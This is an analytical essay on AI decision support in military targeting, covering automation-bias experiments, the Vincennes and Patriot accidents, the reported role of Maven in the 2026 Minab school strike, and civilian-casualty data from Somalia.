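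A computer can compare 1,000 estimates of civilian deaths with a cut-off almost instantly, but the result can differ sharply from a judgment of proportionality. If the cut-off is 10, a junior officer can approve a strike on a lookout that would probably kill 9 civilians, while a strike that would kill 11 but stop a missile attack on a city goes up for review. The strike on the lookout is much harder to justify. The cut-off also applies to each strike separately, so 100 strikes with an estimate of 4 deaths each could kill 400 civilians without a senior officer reviewing any of the strikes.

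The estimates themselves can be poor, as Israel's phone-based ones were. An estimate of 8 passes a cut-off of 10 even if the true number could easily be 15. Dorsey adds that a commander can stay close to an early figure even when new information suggests a different one. She also warns that long target lists and time pressure can lead staff to skip checks on the targets altogether.

Senior officers cannot examine every strike, so it is reasonable for their staff to use a numerical cut-off to decide which cases to send them. A low cut-off can also restrain junior officers, and a strike below it must still satisfy the law. Dorsey worries that commanders will rely on the number alone and "rubber-stamp" any strike below the cut-off. She quotes an Israeli officer from Abraham's investigation who said that in practice proportionality "did not exist". That is one anonymous account, but it fits other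 testimony about how quickly officers approved some strikes.

Jones and Kinsella write that Lavender and Gospel "have been programmed to accept" up to 100 civilian deaths for a single fighter. Kingsley reports that military leaders ordered the limits, which makes more sense because such limits are a policy choice. Leaders who want a faster chain have a reason to set a high limit, because every strike above it has to wait for a senior officer. When the Israeli leadership let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike, it removed that wait from many strikes without any new software.

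## How people respond to machine advice

An officer's approval, whatever its legal standing, stops a machine's mistake only if the officer notices the mistake. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how often people notice such mistakes, mostly in aviation and medicine and more recently in military tasks.

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine raised no alert. Suppose software analyzing drone video labels a water tanker as a missile launcher. An officer who accepts the label and approves a strike makes an error of commission. The officer makes an error of omission if the software fails to mark a clinic and he or she overlooks the red crescent on its roof because no warning appeared.

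Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. For example, software might correctly mark a building as a clinic, and an officer might overrule it because he remembers the building as a barracks. Patients could die as a result, so distrusting the machine is not always safe. An officer who rejected every recommendation would catch all the software's errors but get no use from it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that a test of reviewers should count both the errors they catch and the correct advice they accept.

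### Why a better machine's errors can be harder to catch

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 5 per cent of them, or 50, are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the errors let 10 through. If they catch only 40 per cent, 30 get through.

Reviewers may well catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves. Someone who finds a mistake in every tenth file has good reason to check the next one, but after 200 correct files in a row, checking starts to feel like wasted effort. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of experiments in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin add that AI errors now tend to be plausible falsehoods instead of obvious failures.

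Reviewers can therefore cancel out an improvement in the software if they catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose an older version made 100 errors in 1,000 cases and reviewers caught 80, so 20 got through. If a new version makes only 50 errors but reviewers catch just 40 per cent of them, 30 get through. Reviewers must catch more than 60 per cent for the new version to do better than the old one. The effect is limited when software is very accurate, because if it makes only one error in 1,000 cases, no more than one can get through even if nobody checks.

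Some of the evidence comes from medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, cites a meta-analysis which found that wrong advice from clinical software made a wrong judgement 26 per cent more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI.

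People skip independent checks more often when they have a lot to think about, according to research summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). The evidence on time pressure is less consistent, and *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes that its effect may depend on the task. Officers who approve targets in a hurry plausibly miss more errors, but the experiments do not show how much of that comes from lack of time and how much from having to handle other things at once.

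### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point in May 2025 on a simple version of an air-defence task. Each cadet had to identify ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of their wings and tails, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most trials the cadet then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change the answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in training. They decided at random whether the advice was right.

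The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in an earlier survey. The main analysis covers only the easier half of the trials, in which the picture contained enough information to check the advice.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice round | 77% | 52% |
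| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all easy trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two sets of figures for wrong advice differ because they have different denominators. The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all the easy trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The 8.3 and 18.2 per cent come from a model of 870 trials in which the AI was wrong, adjusted for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge and opinions of AI. About half of the advice was wrong, so the rates roughly double. The higher figures are more useful for judging a safeguard because they measure how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong, which for cadets was about one time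 in 12.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. This probably overstates the aversion, because they counted every failure to switch answers as a rejection, even though many participants had presumably given the right answer already. If half of the trials had correct advice, both groups "rejected" it about 90 per cent of the time by this count. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

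The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is encouraging, but the study can't show that their training was the cause. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI tools had become much more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference between the groups, but knowledge of AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice either.

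The experiment did not test errors of omission. Participants always gave their own answer first and could not revise it if no advice came. They were also students answering a survey for a small amount of course credit, with no lives at stake. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers and a former Pentagon official, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

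The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when an adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in training, while the matched public hardly distinguished between the two. Relying on such a label is sensible when it is accurate, but in the experiment the label had no connection with whether the advice was right. A supplier that exaggerated its testing could therefore mislead an officer who relied on the label.

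### A little knowledge of AI

The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults. They expected reliance on AI to rise and then level off as people learned more about it, and the results matched. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most.

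Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject. If learning about AI causes the change, a short introductory course could leave soldiers more likely to follow wrong advice than no course at all. But the survey compared different people at one time rather than following anyone through a course. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents correctly answered its questions about how AI works, so it is also weak evidence about experts.

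### Why the experiments disagree

People were much easier to sway in the drone simulation described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In the first of two experiments, 135 participants saw a rapid series of eight images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot, which had warned them that it could be wrong, agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

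When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. Those who changed their answer had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who did not. Participants also became more confident in answers the robot agreed with, even though its agreement was random.

Holbrook and colleagues' participants could check the robot's opinion only against a fading memory, whereas the easier pictures at West Point contained enough information to determine the answer. That may explain much of the difference between the results. Holbrook and colleagues did not try to reproduce real targeting procedures, but officers often have to judge a recommendation from incomplete evidence that they cannot examine again.

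An Israeli study that came closer to real targeting found the opposite tendency. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a detailed replica of an AI targeting system and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from the AI, especially if many civilians might die. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that the experiments showed no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

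The result is good evidence that soldiers won't simply approve whatever a machine proposes. But they could refuse more strikes without being any better at spotting the mistaken ones. An officer who rejected a quarter of the AI's recommendations at random would stop a quarter of the mistaken strikes and a quarter of the justified ones.

This caution seems at odds with the Israeli officer's account of spending about 20 seconds on each Lavender target, but both could be accurate. Participants in an experiment know that researchers are studying their choices, while the officers in Gaza were working through long lists during a war, for leaders who wanted more targets. Kahn and colleagues also point out that procedures requiring staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants will lead to mistakes even when no operator is biased. Press reports have blamed over-reliance on AI for the Minab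 school strike. If they are right, it matters whether the over-reliance came from individual analysts or from their instructions.

Senior American officers say their trust in an AI system depends on what it does. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers read descriptions of AI used in a fictional war, with nine features varied at random, and rated their trust in each system. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people kept some control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Trust fell to 0.47 for systems whose use killed the most civilians. International regulation raised trust by about 0.1 compared with no regulation, but trust did not depend on whether China or Russia had the same technology.

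These ratings measure attitudes, and an officer who is wary of AI in a survey may still accept its advice during a busy night shift. The descriptions also stated how many civilians would die, which a commander cannot know in advance. The survey is better evidence of which systems officers would welcome than of how carefully they would check those systems.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot

Ding traced the Vincennes and Patriot accidents partly to how the Pentagon bought the systems, but the crews also erred in opposite ways. The Vincennes crew disregarded correct data, while the Patriot crews trusted software that was wrong.

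The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, and the ship's captain had less than a minute for the final decision, according to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). A sailor repeatedly reported, eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen must have shown it climbing. The investigators consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced that an attack is under way may reject information that does not fit. The officer advising the captain on air threats could have checked the altitude on a console in front of him, but he passed the report on without looking. He later said he had "no reason to doubt" his crew.

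The investigation does not support Kahn and colleagues' claim that the disaster was a case of algorithm aversion, in which the ship's Aegis system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the answer. Aegis tracked the aircraft accurately, but it was not designed to identify aircraft types, and that judgement remained with the crew. They believed they faced an F-14 fighter partly because an operator's equipment picked up an identification code that Iranian F-14s used. The code may have come from a different aircraft, because the operator had left his equipment set to the area around the airport. The crew relied on this misleading signal and then ignored accurate altitude data that should have made them doubt it.

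Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably did not determine the captain's decision. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal.

In 2003 the Patriot system classified one friendly aircraft as an anti-radar missile and another as a ballistic missile, and crews fired on both. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system operated largely automatically and that operators were trained to trust its software. This approach would make sense under heavy missile attack, when there is no time for discussion, but in 30 days of war Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified one flight in 4,000 as a missile,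 it would have reported about ten false missiles in addition to the nine real ones.

A Patriot crew that doubted the software had few ways to check it. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and the batteries had weak links to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which said that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

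### Which remedies have been tested

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). This is not enough on its own, since Holbrook's participants did decide first and still reversed most of the answers that the robot disputed. It is also hard to apply to a list of proposed targets, because an officer who sees a building on the list already knows that the software flagged it. A unit could address this by adding buildings that the software had scored as harmless and hiding all the scores. The officer would spend some time on buildings that nobody intended to strike, but the unit would learn how often its reviewers can tell them from the proposed targets.

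Explanations of an AI's advice have a mixed record. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, and did not make decisions more accurate than showing only the AI's answer and its confidence. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. An officer can check a statement that a named phone was at a given address at 14.10 if the original record is attached, but cannot check "behaviour consistent with a militant".

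In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the gap between AI and human intelligence. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations also promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations. That would be a benefit, but greater acceptance is an improvement only where the recommendations are sound.

Independent checks have better support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs make users think critically about a system's output and verify it for themselves. On the Vincennes, a glance at a console would have exposed the altitude error. But checks have to be easy, because people make fewer corrections when each takes more work. Crowe recommended that the Navy consider adding the missing indicator of rising or falling altitude to the ship's main display. The Los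 Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon also planned psychological testing for Aegis operators.

Training is the remedy officials mention most readily, but the evidence for it is still thin. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit, although the experiment did not compare cadets with and without AI training. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), whose case studies include Army and Navy air defence, recommends combining training with changes to design and procedures.

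Such changes can be slow, as they were with the Patriot. After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army commander requested a study of human performance, according to the Army Research Laboratory, which carried it out. The study's two main recommendations, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, were to return effective control to the operators and to reconsider how much expertise they need. The Defense Science Board also called for more operator control, which would require new software, displays and training. In 2013, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, reported that Patriot training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements.

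## What operations have shown: the Minab strike and the Somalia record

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The strike is the best-documented failure of a campaign that relied heavily on AI decision support, although most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. A single strike cannot show whether such software raises or lowers civilian harm overall. The most direct attempt to measure this effect concerns Somalia, where the American military introduced Maven's detection software in December 2017.

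### A naval base becomes a school

The school building was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the Iranian military. Satellite images from 2016 showed a fence between the school and the rest of the base, and a separate entrance, according to a CNN report that Common Dreams summarises. Bloomberg's September investigation dated the completed walls and entrances to 2017, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

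In 2019, an American analyst recorded that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school. But the analyst entered the note in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the target database, the official records from which staff draw strike lists. Officials reviewed the site several more times in later years without updating the database. These details come from press reports, which members of the U.S. Senate (2026) restated in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

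One of those senators, Kaine (2026), wrote separately that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a legitimate military target. It is unclear what the reviewers looked at. If they checked only the existing record, each review would have repeated the old label and made it look better supported, as happened before the Belgrade embassy bombing.

*US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, still labelled the building as military when it passed the data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Central Command then used outdated data to create the strike's coordinates, according to Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore's CNN report, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

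### The warnings and the rush for targets

Senior officers had a further chance to catch the error. Common Dreams reports that three sources told CNN these officers received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

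Commanders approved the targets anyway. Two of the sources in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* said commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The sources said this decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

The rush is partly explained by a Bloomberg report, relayed by Erfan, that an order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February and staff had far less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. But the senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. If all 1,000 of the first day's targets had needed a fresh check, and an analyst took two hours to obtain and study a recent image of each, twenty-five analysts working eight hours a day could have finished in ten days. The real figures may be quite different, but there was probably time to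 check a fixed target like this one.

A warning about old data is also easy to dismiss when it applies to much of a target list. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers University, noted that the intelligence on many of the targets was more than a decade old. If 500 records carry the same warning and each has a 99 per cent chance of still being correct, a commander who ignores the warning is very likely to be right about any one target but should expect about five mistakes in total. The chance that all 500 records are correct is less than 1 per cent.

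The Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, according to Bloomberg. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

### The attack and the death toll

The school was closing when the missiles hit. Staff had heard that war had begun and were calling parents, many of whom said they had half an hour or less to collect their children. According to Airwars (2026), a British group that records civilian casualties, a teacher who survived told reporters that the first missile hit the school steps at around 11.16 a.m. and the second hit the building less than a minute later. After the first explosion, the principal moved some pupils to the prayer room, and the second missile hit that area too. Airwars counts at least two missiles, while Just Security's *When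 Intelligence Fails* says that three struck the compound.

The best-supported death tolls are 156 and 157. The prosecutor of Minab County announced the lower figure in April after an investigation that included DNA testing. The dead were 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old foetus. Airwars matched names across dozens of sources and counted at least 157 deaths, including 123 children aged 13 or under. A UN mission also reported 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

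Many news reports give higher figures. In March an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026) put the toll at 165 or more, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put it at 175 or more. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180 in May. Cohen, citing Iranian state media, gives 168 children and 14 adults. But the prosecutor said 168 was the earlier figure for all the dead, so some reports may have mistaken that total for the number of children and then counted the adults twice.

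### The dispute over Maven's part

Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. Bloomberg also reported, according to Erfan, that Pentagon investigators listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Maven had reduced the work of building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. If that is right, the staff made an error of omission by relying on Maven to catch the problem.

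Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". But after the strike it added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inaccuracies "that human review missed". Erfan sees this as a fix for the gap that investigators had found. Adding the check does not mean Palantir was at fault for its absence, particularly if nobody had ordered one. Since Palantir could build the feature within months, the staff's expectation was evidently not absurd, but somebody should have told them that Maven did not yet have it.

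Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives the opposing account. In it, former military leaders say that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. They say that the base at Minab would have been a "deliberate" target, which staff select in advance, and that it probably came from a list the United States had compiled over decades. Military lawyers review that list, they say, and human reviewers would have checked the targets again in the day or two before the strike. The former leaders are describing the normal procedure and may not know whether staff followed it for Minab.

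Both accounts could be largely true, because "recommended" can mean different things. Maven might have detected the building in new imagery and classed it as military. More probably, it took an existing entry from the target database and put it on a list for the first day. In that case the software repeated a mistake people had already made, but an officer who saw the recommendation could have taken it for independent confirmation.

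Other parts of Maven may also have been involved. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, then built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Pentagon AI chief Cameron Stanley said Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed munitions. Neither report shows which functions staff used for Minab.

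The CNN and Bloomberg accounts also appear to conflict. CNN's sources described warnings that commanders bypassed, while Bloomberg's sources said that Maven flagged nothing. The warnings may have been in the database but missing from Maven's display, in which case the connection between the two systems was part of the problem. Or the warnings may have been about the age of the records in general, while the staff expected Maven to notice that this particular building was a school. Records of what each officer saw on the screen could settle this.

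David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he thought a human had made the final decision. He is very likely right, but the dispute is mainly about what that person believed and how much Maven contributed to that belief.

The Pentagon has had much of the evidence for months. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military knew almost immediately that the school's site had been hit. Within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment, which pointed to American responsibility. The third stage is a full review of the imagery and other intelligence, usually by the DIA, and as of early July nobody had ordered it. Cohen's sources said the Pentagon was "in damage control" and that Central Command had restricted access to interviews that could have helped other commanders avoid similar mistakes.

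Another official gave Cohen a more innocent explanation, saying that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and needed more time because the failures went back years. The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, but these were still unpublished in late October.

### Which failures needed AI?

Most of the reported failures at Minab could have happened in an armed force with no AI at all.

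| Reported failure | Could it have happened without AI? |
|---|---|
| The database still listed the school as a military site | Yes: officials did not correct the record |
| The 2019 note stayed in a separate tool | Yes: the tool and the database had no connection |
| Later reviews left the record unchanged | Yes: reviewers made a similar mistake over the Belgrade embassy |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Yes, though a shorter list would have been easier to check |
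| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Yes: the Pentagon had cut the staff |
| Staff expected Maven to flag bad intelligence | No |

The effect of the pace is the hardest to judge. Without Maven, staff might have prepared 500 targets for the first day instead of 1,000, with more time for each. They might then have left the naval base off the list, or an analyst might have looked at a recent picture of it. But planners could equally have kept the base on the shorter list and relied on the same record.

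Minab is also a good argument for more software. A system that linked the 2019 note to the target record would have shown every later reviewer the word "school". A language model could take 1,000 target records and compare them overnight with every other report about the same places, which no small team could do by hand. Palantir's new feature appears to be this kind of check.

Such a check helps only if commanders act on the result, and at Minab they reportedly went ahead despite warnings. Still, a warning that an analyst reported in 2019 that the site was a school is much harder to dismiss than a notice that a record is old. The Pentagon could test the new feature on the Minab file as it stood the day before the strike, and on other past targets whose true use is now known.

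### Barisha and other strikes that used AI

AI probably made more difference in an earlier strike, near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most of their surveillance was aimed at the compound. About 300 metres away, three farm workers were driving home from an olive press. Maven's software detected their vehicle, which human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two of the men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm.

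Shabibi (2026) tells this story in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an investigation for The Intercept and Airwars. The software's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review that it opened after NPR investigated.

A test of accuracy would count this detection as a success, because there was a vehicle. The mistake was to treat it as a threat, and the detection offered little help with that judgement. An unexpected vehicle during a raid could have been bringing enemy fighters, in which case the same alert might have saved American soldiers. The alert also gave the commander a decision to make about a vehicle he would otherwise probably have seen later or not at all. A longer look at the vehicle might have protected the three men, but a better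 detector would not have.

Barisha alone is a poor basis for judging the software, because the cases that become public are mostly the ones that ended badly. If Maven detects a vehicle and a closer look shows a family inside, nobody fires and no journalist hears about it.

A February 2024 strike in Iraq that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, shows how difficult it is to collect a fairer sample. A senior American official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later acknowledged that it had killed him unintentionally. Airwars (2026), in a joint investigation with The Independent, reported that this was apparently the first civilian death the United States has officially acknowledged in an AI-assisted strike. When the investigators asked about AI's role, a military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes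 had used it.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Researchers cannot separate strikes that used AI from those that did not, so Shabibi compared the two years before Maven arrived in Somalia with the two years after, using Airwars data on alleged American strikes there since 2007. According to Manson's reporting, Maven reached Baledogle, a Somali airbase that housed American special forces, in December 2017. The figures below come from the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the deaths per strike and the changes, which are calculated from those figures.

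| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes, and about 19 came from a higher average number of deaths per strike.

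The increase in harm per strike could easily be due to chance. The rates of one in seven and one in five represent about nine of 64 strikes and about 31 of 153. With so few strikes, a gap this large would appear about one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed. Death counts vary even more, because a few strikes can dominate a total. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes an official report on the 2025 bombing of Yemen, in which two attacks killed more people than Airwars' minimum count for all 217 of these strikes in Somalia.

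The records also have problems. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019. The collector therefore changed in the middle of the "after" period, and more thorough recording in 2019 could look like more harm. The same page gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007. Shabibi's two periods total 104 in only four years, so the comparison probably includes strikes for which American responsibility is less certain.

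Official casualty figures cannot be relied on alone. In April 2018 an American strike near the Somali town of El Buur killed a woman and a child. Africa Command, which runs American operations on the continent, announced the next day that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, and corrected this only a year later, according to The Intercept (2019). In early 2020 the command still maintained that those were the only two civilian casualties from hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade, according to The Intercept (2020). The Intercept (2023) reported that a Pentagon investigation acknowledged both deaths but found that the unit had followed standard procedures.

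### The software or the rules?

The American government also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, shortly before Maven arrived. Until then, officers had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. President Trump relaxed those requirements by designating part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more widely.

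Looser rules could explain the whole pattern even if Maven had no effect. If officers no longer need near certainty, they will approve more strikes, and more of those strikes will harm civilians.

Strike numbers under later presidents support this explanation. American forces carried out 219 strikes in Somalia during Trump's first term and 51 during Joe Biden's four years, according to Task & Purpose. The military kept developing and using Maven throughout Biden's term, so adopting the software did not commit it to a high rate of strikes. In 2026, with Trump back in office, Africa Command counted at least 104 by the end of November, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026), by Dave DeCamp. It is unclear how much units in Somalia used Maven in each period. The totals also do not show whether individual strikes became more or less dangerous to civilians.

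The Intercept (2025) reports that counts of civilian casualties also rose in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen after Trump relaxed the rules in his first term. But the military introduced Maven in Iraq and Syria in the same month as in Somalia, so the data from those two countries cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the software. A better comparison would divide the Somali strikes into those under the old rules, those under the new rules before Maven, and those under the new rules with Maven. The second group would cover only a few months of 2017 and might be too small to show much.

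The software may still have contributed. Shabibi notes that the rise in strikes is consistent with Maven's purpose of finding more targets, faster. As in Gaza, permission to strike more people matters more when software can find them. The early detectors were also inaccurate in new terrain, with accuracy below 30 per cent and sometimes below 10 per cent, according to Manson's book. They may have done better in Somalia, because the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version of the investigation).

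Shabibi's main finding is that no evidence supports advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somali figures support this finding, but they do not show that Maven caused the additional deaths, as many readers will conclude from The Intercept's headline. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. The comparison is also a weak guide to Maven in 2026, which does far more than the detectors that reached Baledogle in 2017. Palantir responded to the investigation by calling its technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but Bot Mutiny's summary of the reply includes no supporting figures.

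### What data would settle it

Harm per strike and total harm need to be measured separately, because a system could make every strike safer and still lead to more civilian deaths by making more strikes possible. In Somalia, the number of strikes rose from 64 to 153, so deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 per cent to keep the total at 25.

To measure how AI affects harm per strike, the Pentagon would need to record whether AI detected, proposed, ranked or checked each target. It should also record the rules in force, the type of target and how many civilians staff expected the strike to harm. Investigators outside the unit would need to count the actual casualties. Researchers could then compare strikes with and without AI from the same months and under the same rules. If units received Maven at different times, it would also help to compare those that had it with those still waiting.

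Researchers would need about 680 strikes with AI and 680 without to detect a rise in the share of harmful strikes from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 with the usual statistical reliability. Shabibi's two periods combined had only 217 strikes. The 13,000 targets of the Iran campaign would be more than enough if some of the strikes did not use AI and the military knew which ones.

Records of rejected targets matter just as much. If Maven's new feature removed 30 schools and clinics from target lists this year, that would be strong evidence of a benefit, but it would not appear in counts of the dead. Reviewers would need to confirm that the rejected buildings were schools and clinics.

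Published evidence is becoming scarcer. DeCamp reports that Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. The Pentagon has also reassigned personnel who investigated civilian deaths, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

An experiment could avoid some of these problems. The military could assemble several hundred past targets that it has since correctly identified, including some that turned out to be schools, homes or empty buildings. It could then randomly assign teams to review them with or without the software, under the time limits of a real campaign. For each team, it would count both the military targets wrongly rejected and the civilian sites wrongly approved. The test would not reproduce every condition of war, but the military could run it without waiting for more strikes.

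## When both sides decide faster: crises and nuclear warning

Iran had little influence over how quickly American commanders planned the first day of that war, but between two nuclear-armed states, each side's pace affects the other's. Inadvertent escalation happens when a conflict grows more severe although neither side intended it. In *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, Johnson (2021) revisits Cold War thinking on the subject to ask whether AI raises the risk.

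### How one side's precautions become the other's warning

Suppose two nuclear-armed neighbours are in a dispute over their border. The northern army fears a strike on its bases, so it moves its missile launchers into a forest. Southern satellites photograph the empty garages, and software flags this as preparation for an attack. From above, moving a launcher to hide it looks much like preparing to fire it. The southern air force loads its bombers and spreads them over more airfields, which northern software flags in turn. Every order so far was defensive, but each gave the other side more evidence of a coming attack.

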